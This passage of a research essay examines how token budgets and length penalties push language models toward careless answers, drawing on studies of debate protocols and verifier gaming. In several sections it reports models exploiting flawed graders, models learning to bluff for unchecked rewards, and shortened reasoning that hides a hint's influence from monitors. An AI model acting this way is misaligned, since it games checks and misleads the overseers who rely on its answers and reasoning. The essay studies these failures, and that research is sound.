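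- If the system scores the late answers as wrong, slow answers average only 0.4. Quick ones average 0.5, so training makes the model quicker and less accurate.

Leaving out late answers can also do harm. If every slow answer is missing, the batch contains no evidence that slow answers are better. If only some are missing and those are mostly right, slow answers will look worse than they are.

Both companies take precautions. DeepSeek limits how many answers from each dataset can be in progress and can discard short answers that come back early. Solar's developers generate several times as many answers as the first batch needs, which gives the long ones time to finish. Long answers are also more likely to contain tokens from an outdated version of the model. Solar's system excludes only those tokens from training.

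### Several questions under one budget

Unlike these methods, sharing a budget among questions lets a model use tokens saved on one question for another. Yang and colleagues trained two models on prompts that contained three mathematics problems and allowed 5,120 tokens in total. The reward was the share of problems solved, plus a component for the correct format. The reward did not penalize tokens within the limit, but a long chain of reasoning on the first problem could leave too few for the third. After training, the models also used 16 to 63 percent fewer tokens on single problems. The larger model became more accurate on all five tests, while the smaller one improved on three and lost 6.7 and 3.8 percentage points on the other two.

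With only three problems, a model can't use the computation it saves to attempt a fourth. In an evaluation from *SmartThinker* (2025), a model can use saved computation to attempt more problems. It works through up to 30 competition problems in one conversation until it reaches a token limit, and its score is the number it has solved. At a limit of about 16,000 tokens, SmartThinker-7B attempted an average of 12.2 problems and DeepSeek-R1-7B attempted 4.2.

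Two tests from August 2026 use fixed sets of questions. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), the prompt gives each question's point value and the total number of tokens the model may use. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a model six problems and either 20 or 80 percent of the tokens or tool actions it would use without a limit. They note that tasks in real workloads also share budgets. More than a tenth of the people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run at least three agents at a time in a given week, drawing on limited quotas.

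With an endless supply of questions, the model from the earlier example should stop much sooner. Suppose each question takes another 100 tokens for reading it and stating the answer. To get as many right answers as possible from a limited number of tokens, the model has to maximize

(1 − e^(−t/1000)) / (t + 100).

This ratio is highest when one more token on the current question adds as much as the average token does. With x = t/1000, this condition is eˣ = x + 1.1, so x ≈ 0.416. The model should therefore stop after about 416 tokens, when it has a 34 percent chance of being right. The table shows what different stopping points yield with a budget of 100,000 tokens.

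| Reasoning tokens per question | Accuracy | Questions answered | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,605 | 99% | 21 | 21 |
| 2,303 | 90% | 42 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 91 | 57 |
| 416 | 34% | 194 | 66 |
| 100 | 10% | 500 | 48 |

Stopping at 416 tokens triples the number of right answers compared with thinking until nearly certain, but also produces 128 wrong ones. Doubling the score for a right answer doesn't change when the model stops, and neither does the multiplier M. On a single question, a length penalty of 0.66 per thousand tokens would make the model stop at the same point, because a thousand tokens spent on other questions yield 0.66 right answers.

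Thinking benefits the model only because each question has a fixed overhead. With an overhead of 10 tokens, the model should stop after 138 tokens, at 13 percent accuracy. With an overhead of 1,000 tokens, which questions about a long document might have, it should continue to 1,146 tokens, at 68 percent accuracy.

Lucky guesses strengthen the incentive to answer carelessly. Suppose a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so that accuracy after t tokens of reasoning is 1 − 0.75e^(−t/1000). Guessing at once takes 100 tokens and yields 2.5 right answers per thousand tokens. Reasoning adds at most 0.75 right answers per thousand tokens, so the model should always guess at once. With its 100,000 tokens, it would answer 1,000 questions and get 250 right. With these numbers, guessing at once is best whenever a blind guess has at least a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

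Negative scores are easier to use in training than in a market, because a grader can give them without asking for a deposit and the model can't refuse the job. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. The model should then reason for 416 tokens again, which gives 51 percent accuracy, including lucky guesses. Getting careful answers takes larger deductions. On questions where blind guesses never succeed, a deduction of one point moves the best stopping point to 1,735 tokens and 82 percent accuracy, and a deduction of nine points moves it to 3,915 tokens and 98 percent.

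### How fast accuracy rises with effort

The payment rules that made haste unprofitable without fines relied on the Unique Inner State Assumption. It says that, apart from lucky guesses, a prover's chance of being right rises no faster than the share of the full computation it does. The example violates this assumption. If a full computation means reaching 99 percent accuracy, it takes 4,705 tokens, including the overhead. Stopping after 416 tokens of reasoning uses 11 percent of that total, with overhead counted, and gives a 34 percent chance of being right. For the assumption to hold along the whole accuracy curve, the chance of a lucky guess, ε, would have to be 0.87, but a blind guess in this example is never right.

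The same happens with any curve on which each token adds less than the one before. Such a curve lies above the straight line between its endpoints, and that line is the highest the assumption allows.

Recent models have curves of this kind on many tests, but how far the curves rise above the line depends on how hard the questions are. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports accuracy and length at effort levels from 25 to 100. The next table treats effort 100 as the full computation.

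| Test | Accuracy at effort 25 | Accuracy at effort 100 | Tokens used at effort 25, as a share of those at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena Apex 2025, very hard competition problems | 25.3% | 65.6% | 34% |
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% | about 40% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 89.6% | 90.9% | 32–50% |

On the science questions, the lowest setting gives 99 percent of the full accuracy for at most half the tokens, so a model with many such questions could use it to get about twice as many right answers from the same token budget. On the Apex problems, the lowest setting gives 39 percent of the full accuracy for 34 percent of the tokens. That is close to what the assumption allows, and using this setting would yield only about 14 percent more right answers.

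These figures don't show what the first few hundred tokens contribute. Several researchers have examined this by interrupting a model and making it answer. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,388 tokens of reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that nearly half its output could be cut with little loss of accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), early tokens raised R1-32B's accuracy by 3.2 percent per 500 tokens, and tokens beyond 12,000 lowered it. Accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while the hardest problems benefited from up to about 8,000.

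Zhai and colleagues found even larger gains from the first steps of reasoning. They took chains of reasoning that had led four models to right answers on two mathematics tests, and made each model answer after every step. Between 61 and 93 percent of the steps came after the model first gave the right answer. On the hardest problems in one of the tests, the share was lower, at 46 to 85 percent. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the model could answer correctly after the first step in at least half of the chains. The method exaggerates the waste because it leaves out every chain that ended in a wrong answer and counts the first right answer even if it was a lucky guess.

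Stopping at the right moment also requires knowing the solution. *ThinkBrake* (2025) found that an observer with this knowledge would have saved 54 percent of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning tokens in mathematics by stopping the model as soon as it had the right answer. Shorter reasoning is not always careless, because stopping then would also have prevented some errors in which the model found the right answer, kept going and ended with a wrong one.

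### Buying less reasoning

Such curves give people who pay for models a reason to buy less reasoning. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at different effort settings and compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On one set of programming tasks, the average cost for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. In the most extreme case, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

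Turning reasoning off can cost more. GPT-5.6-luna, a related model, averaged 5.4 calls per task at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off. It cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning, mainly because it reprocessed its growing history of actions at each call.

This puts pressure on developers first, and affects the model only if they respond by changing its training or replacing it. DeepSeek's developers say they trained the model with adjustable effort because of the cost of output tokens. They offer customers effort levels of 50, 75 and 100, and report that levels between 60 and 80 achieve most of the maximum level's accuracy with less than half the tokens. Customers' bills can therefore lead developers to penalize length in training.

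How customers count wrong answers determines what kind of model this produces. A developer that chose models only by right answers per dollar would maximize the same ratio as in the example, and might prefer a model that is right 34 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues propose that users start at the lowest effort and raise it only after an answer fails a check. In their tests, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. But it requires a reliable check, because customers without one pay for cheap wrong answers as readily as for cheap right ones.

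### What honesty costs in a debate

Some researchers propose debate for questions too hard for people to grade. One model defends an answer, another criticizes it, and a human judge decides who wins. The amount of computation each model needs matters because a false claim can take little computation to make and a lot to refute. For example, a defender can falsely claim that a large number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. The critic can quickly establish that a factor exists, but may not be able to find the range it is in.

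The original version of debate put no limit on the models' computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires that the honest side can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the defender in this protocol goes through the whole computation step by step, and the critic can stop the defender at any step for the judge to check. The honest defender's work therefore grows with the length of the complete argument.

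Two later protocols avoid writing out the complete argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the defender splits a claim into q sub-claims, and the critic only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. The paper bounds the work an honest critic needs to compete with the defender, relative to the defender's own work. The bound grows roughly eightfold with each additional sub-claim, so q has to stay small.

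*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the critic picks one sub-claim at random to pursue, and the defender loses if its argument depends too heavily on a few sub-claims. For example, a defender might claim that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, so the majority favors it. If the majority is actually against it, at least a quarter of those 66 papers must be misreported, so picking one of them at random finds a misreported paper with probability at least 1/4. If the argument has five levels like this, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Catching it 99 percent of the time may take about 4,700 debates, far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of the argument.

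Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count only what the judge has to read. As in Azar and Micali's 2013 protocol, one side writes down the value of every gate in a circuit. Here, though, the critic points to the faulty gate, so the judge doesn't have to pick one at random. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits. The debaters can have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't account for how much computation they use.

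These guarantees cover one question at a time, or the average over questions debated one by one. None covers a debater that has to divide a limited compute budget among many debates. In the example with 99 papers and five levels, an honest defender has to answer 495 sub-questions, while a careless one can invent its answers and may go uncaught in a single debate 1,023 times out of 1,024. If the judge holds only one debate per question and the defender has many questions waiting, the careless defender can win far more debates with the same computation.

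## Do models answer carelessly when computation is scarce?

Length penalties, token caps and shared budgets all encourage a model to stop reasoning early. Using fewer tokens doesn't prove that a model is careless, because many of the tokens it saves may not have contributed to its answer. The accuracy of the shorter answers, especially on hard questions, and the steps missing from them are better evidence. Researchers have mostly tested these pressures one at a time, and apparently haven't yet tested them on a model trained with a fixed compute budget and an endless supply of tasks.

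### Fewer tokens, same accuracy

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, solve each training problem four times, then trained it mainly on the two shortest correct solutions. After two rounds, the model used 34 percent fewer tokens on 8,983 new problems and answered 82.0 percent of them correctly, compared with 82.2 percent before.

This method could have taught the model to guess, since a lucky guess also produces a short correct solution. Guessing should show most clearly on multiple-choice questions, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a large set of them, fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

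To find out what thinking the training had removed, Lorup interrupted both models every 2,048 tokens and made them answer. In the original model, 54 percent of the thinking on hard problems and 64 percent on a mixed set came after the answer had stopped changing. This late thinking made up 86 percent of what the training removed.

Late reasoning is somewhat useful: it usually confirms the answer, but occasionally corrects it. When Lorup stopped the original model as soon as three interruptions in a row gave the same answer, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 points. Still, Concise-9B dropped much of the late reasoning without a comparable loss of accuracy.

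*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) gives an example of such checks. A model found the right answer to a problem and then verified it seven more times. One trained version of the model made three of these checks, and another made none. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the trained versions were as accurate as the original at every level of difficulty, so most of the checks they skipped were redundant.

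Long reasoning can also be a sign of a wrong answer. *Re²* (2026) compared 128 answers to each problem and found that, even for the same problem, shorter answers were more often right. In most wrong answers, the reasoning had already gone wrong in its first fifth, and the model rarely recovered. Training on short correct answers therefore partly selects for reasoning that started well.

Wasted tokens best explain all these results. The length of a model's usual answer overstates the theory's honest cost C. A model that uses two thirds of its usual tokens may still do nearly all the work the problem requires.

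### Where shortening costs accuracy

The hardest problems are an exception. In Lorup's main comparison, both models had to answer after 32,000 tokens of thinking. The original reached that limit on 213 of 1,276 hard problems, and Concise-9B on 93. When Lorup let the unfinished answers continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer problems than the original (95 percent interval 1 to 49), 15 of them in competition mathematics. The solutions used to train Concise-9B had to fit into about 8,000 tokens, so this training included no very long solutions that succeeded.

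*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lets readers separate the effect of a length penalty from that of further training. The next table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% (4,777) | 26.7% (12,571) | 42.3% (9,988) |
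| Rewards without a length penalty | 85.7% (2,594) | 32.5% (8,027) | 45.7% (6,613) |
| Same rewards, adaptive penalty | 86.5% (1,597) | 34.0% (4,915) | 46.5% (4,367) |
| Same rewards, fixed penalty per step | 83.7% (1,276) | 25.2% (3,264) | 42.7% (2,930) |

Compared with training without a penalty, the adaptive penalty cut tokens by almost 40 percent on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and accuracy did not fall. The fixed penalty cut tokens by half on MATH-500 and lowered accuracy by 2 points. On the much harder AIME 2024, it cut tokens by 59 percent and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

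The incentive to save tokens explains this pattern well. Accuracy levels off later on hard problems, so the penalty removes tokens that would still help there. The size of the loss is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a 7-point loss is about two problems.

Part of such losses comes from the training procedure. *DLER* describes runs with a cap of 4,000 tokens in which, at first, all 16 answers to nearly half of the questions scored zero, mostly because they ran over the cap. The model learns nothing from such questions, so it learned mainly from easy ones, and its answers shrank to about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. NVIDIA's researchers then left out questions on which all 16 answers received the same score and made two other changes to the training algorithm. The model then used more of the allowed tokens and recovered its accuracy. *Think Dense, Not Long* likewise attributes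 common losses to how penalties enter the training signal, including a poor match between penalty and difficulty.

Enough pressure to shorten answers can eliminate a model's reasoning. In *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, a fixed deduction for length first led the query-writing model to predict queries directly, with little visible reasoning. Further pressure then removed the reasoning before the model could learn to base its queries on the input without it. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a similar limit. A model with 7 billion parameters could solve grade-school problems with 90 percent less reasoning, but accuracy collapses once answers become too short for a model to handle. These models become careless because the penalty rewards shorter answers and the grader doesn't enforce quality.

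### What the shorter reasoning leaves out

A model can also leave out steps that are unnecessary for reaching its answer but that a human overseer needs. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They used three kinds of length pressure: a cap, a target length stated in the prompt, and a bonus for being shorter than other answers to the same problem.

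They first tested how well a model's reasoning predicts its answers. Other models read the reasoning about one case, such as a patient's risk of diabetes, and predicted the model's answer for a similar case. In 11 of 15 settings, the reasoning helped less with these predictions after training. Most of the loss came from less consistent answers, not from missing text. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes only 91 percent of the time for these patients and about half the time for borderline ones. Its reasoning still named blood sugar as the main factor.

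The second test added a misleading hint to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favored a certain wrong answer. A separate model read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. Most of the trained models remained almost as easy to monitor as before, but those with a target of 512 tokens became harder to monitor. When Qwen3-8B followed the hint, its reasoning appeared to ignore the hint in 40 percent of cases, up from 6 percent. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint but presented it as confirmation of its own medical argument.

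An incentive to save tokens explains these omissions only in part. The training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, so mentioning an outside influence used tokens without earning any reward. But when the influence was the user's opinion, the models kept mentioning it even after their reasoning had shrunk by up to 70 percent. Lack of space is not a good explanation either, because the loss depended on how much the training had shortened a model's reasoning, and some models with shorter reasoning omitted less. Shortening need not do any harm, since the cap cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42 percent without making it a worse guide to the model's answers.

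### Several problems in one answer

Putting many problems in one prompt comes closer to making them share a compute budget. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models between 2 and 12 problems at once and limited a reasoning model's whole answer to 32,000 tokens. Efficient-R1-7B in the table is a version of DeepSeek-R1-7B that its developers trained to be brief.

| Model | MATH-500, one problem | MATH-500, 3 to 9 problems | AIME 2024, one problem | AIME 2024, 2 to 5 problems |
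|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 92.1% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.0% | 66.8% | 54.2% | 16.5% |
| Efficient-R1-7B | 88.2% | 76.4% | 50.4% | 22.1% |

In the theory, a prover with more tasks than it can compute reserves enough computation to guess at each one and uses the rest for honest work. The weaker models instead used up much of their reasoning on the first problem, and DeepSeek-R1 often left out later problems. Raising the limit to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference, so running out of tokens can't be the main cause. The models seem unable to divide their effort, a skill that training on single problems doesn't reward. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, models trained on three problems at a time learned to be brief.

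Brevity can improve accuracy when a prompt contains several problems. Efficient-R1-7B, the briefer model, was 5 points less accurate than DeepSeek-R1-7B on single MATH-500 problems but 10 points more accurate on several at once. With nine problems in a prompt, it solved 66 percent of them and DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 49 percent. A customer who sends many moderately hard problems at once would choose Efficient-R1-7B, even though it is less accurate on single problems.

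### Giving up with tokens to spare

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, coined the term "context anxiety" for changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior near its token limit. This was a developer's observation, not a controlled test. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models for the same behavior with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 12 disks take 4,095. They report that every solution fit comfortably within the models' limits.

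A panel of language models then read the failed answers and identified those in which the model had given up because the task seemed too long. These made up 73 percent of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 42 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20 percent for o4-mini, 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After adjusting for model and puzzle size, answers that expressed worry about the task's length were correct 15 percentage points less often.

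The test did not reward the models for saving tokens. Earlier training with caps might have left them with a habit of giving up, but the experiment can't show this. Igbinedion and colleagues suspect that the models overestimate how many tokens a solution takes. The worried models did overestimate it, by 24 percent, but the researchers asked for the estimate only after the answer, so the overestimate may not be why they gave up.

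A follow-up experiment suggests that models often make this excuse because they lack the ability to solve the puzzle. The researchers trained another model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such worries. On puzzles with seven disks, the share of answers expressing them fell from 63 to 34 percent, but the number of puzzles solved rose only from one to two out of 30. On puzzles with five disks, which the model could already solve fairly well, its accuracy rose from 77 to 83 percent.

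Because the puzzles stayed well within the limits, they neither confirm nor refute Cognition's observation about Sonnet 4.5. They also involve no tools, so they can't show whether an agent running out of context will claim to have run checks it skipped.

Time limits have large effects, but not necessarily because models become careless. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), three coding agents wrote software tests. With 60 seconds per task, on average about 10 percent of the Java tests and 5 percent of the Python tests ran successfully. With 600 seconds, 92 and 91 percent did. The agents normally write a test, run it and repair it, and 60 seconds was often too short to finish, so the low rates don't show that the agents chose to do less work.

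### Cheap ways past a grader

When a grader has a flaw, a model can earn the full reward with very little of the intended work. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics problems with a planted flaw. In one version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader also accepted any negative number. The researchers cut off the models' reasoning at various points, forced an answer and recorded the average reward. Models that had learned to exploit the flaw could earn the reward even when cut off early, while models that solved the problems as intended needed most of their reasoning.

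The resulting curve allows a direct test of the condition for sequential composability. If the chance of payment is at most g + ε at every effort share g, the area under the curve is at most

½ + ε.

A larger area proves that at some point the grader pays too much for the work done. A smaller area doesn't rule this out, because the curve may rise above the line in one place and fall below it in another. Wang and colleagues use the same area to detect cheating, but compare it with the area for the model before training instead of with one half. They measure effort as a share of the model's own reasoning, which is a reasonable stand-in for honest effort because reasoning length changed similarly in cheating and honest models during training. No curve is necessary in the extreme case of a grader that accepts any negative number. Such a grader pays in full for no work, so ε is 1 and cheating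 is worthwhile even without extra tasks.

The cheating models kept writing long reasoning that they didn't need, which is consistent with there being no penalty for using more tokens. The one exception was the smallest model, which stopped reasoning altogether on programming tasks where the flawed grader accepted any program containing the word "else". A poor grader is enough to explain these results, without any shortage of computation.

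Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, even found more cheating with more computation. Their puzzles describe eastbound and westbound trains, and the model must give a rule that separates them, such as "trains with a red car go east". A flawed grader checks only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so a plain list of the eastbound trains passes. The researchers detected such lists by renaming the trains and grading the answer again. GPT-5-mini produced no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

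As one would expect from the theory, 458 of the 498 lists across all models came from the harder half of the puzzles, where finding a real rule takes more work and succeeds less often. But the cheating depended on the grader. When the researchers trained two copies of the same model, the copy trained with the flawed grader learned to cheat, and the copy trained with a grader that renames the trains did not.

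*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a related conjecture about why models guess answers to science questions and then test their guesses. It suggests they do this because guessing is always better than giving up when only the final answer counts. The paper leaves the training experiment for later.

### When training teaches a model to bluff

If payoffs determine what a model learns, one should be able to predict from them whether it ends up working or bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this with small models of up to about 4 billion parameters. In one task, a model says whether a short program is correct. If it answers "correct", it receives b without any check. If it answers "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives r if that input works. For a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b, while an honest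 attempt succeeds with probability p and pays pr on average. Payoffs alone therefore predict honesty when

pr/b > 1.

This was a good first approximation. The researchers tried seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles in which a model must say whether a conclusion follows from given rules. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in persistent bluffing, while nearly all runs did when pr/b was far enough below 1.

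Near the threshold, the outcome depended on more than the starting payoffs. The next table shows results for the harder logic puzzles at pr/b = 0.92, with p measured before this training. Honesty is how often the model gives the honest verdict when bluffing would have been profitable.

| Reward | Honesty after 160 steps |
|---|---|
| Pays r only for attempts that pass the check | 20–47% |
| Pays r for attempts at random, with the same average at the start | 0–0.2% |
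| Pays r only for attempts that pass, after a first phase that paid nothing for bluffs | 78–82% |

Training with a real check makes the model better at honest attempts, which raises p. Honesty recovers if p rises far enough before honest attempts die out, which is the race in the title. Random payment does not reward improvement. The first phase in the last row had already raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, so the current value of pr/b is 1.07. Payoffs therefore predict the result better when recalculated as the model learns.

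They still miss some effects. On the programming task, models in runs just above the threshold first came to bluff almost all the time, because training on correct programs also made them say "correct" more often. Very high rewards for finding bugs made models say "correct" less often. At pr/b = 3, two models recognized only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs, down from 80 and 74 percent.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the bluffing. Before training, the researchers fitted a classifier to the model's internal activity. In the simpler logic puzzles, this classifier could still tell true conclusions from false ones after the model had stopped reporting the difference.

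Another of their tasks shows that fines can lead a model to stop answering. A model solved grade-school problems and could also answer "I don't know" for a score of 0. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one lost λ points. The model was right 70 percent of the time when it answered, so answering has a positive expected score only if λ is below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. In the experiments, a model fined about 3 points kept answering, but with a fine of about 9 points it answered "I don't know" to nearly every problem. Large fines make a model more careful only if it can't escape them by declining to answer, or if it can become accurate enough to expect a positive score despite them.

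None of these rewards penalized computation. A length penalty would favor bluffing by raising the threshold for r, since an honest attempt uses more tokens. With b = 1 and the p of 0.735 measured for one of the programming models, r must be above 1.36 without a penalty. If an attempt uses 2,000 more tokens than a bluff and the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens, r must be above 1.63.

### Twice as many changes to the code

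An output quota puts similar pressure on people who work with AI. In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told each developer to double their monthly number of completed code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output reached about twice its earlier level in the tenth month. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of all changes.

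The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into trivial pieces. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features increased faster than changes overall. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain that the researchers attribute to AI use. This is evidence against a large increase in hasty work, but it doesn't show that the added code was as good as the old code.

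A revert happens only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all changes grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. This test would miss defects that take longer to surface and code that works but is hard to maintain.

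Growth also makes the share of reverts look smaller. The company's volume of changes roughly tripled in a little over a year, growing about 8 percent a month. If developers revert 2 percent of changes three months after making them, reverts make up only 1.6 percent of the changes in any month.

Reviewers showed the clearest sign of haste. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Similarly, a prover with a fixed budget and a growing number of tasks gives a nearly constant number of careful answers and a rising number of quick ones. An approval without comments isn't always careless, and nobody paid these reviewers per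 approval, so limited time explains the pattern better than a reward for haste. But the company measured its target in completed changes, so a quick approval helped meet it as much as a careful one.

Results from open-source AI projects are less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed changes with traceable AI use less often than other changes, by a median of 8 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.
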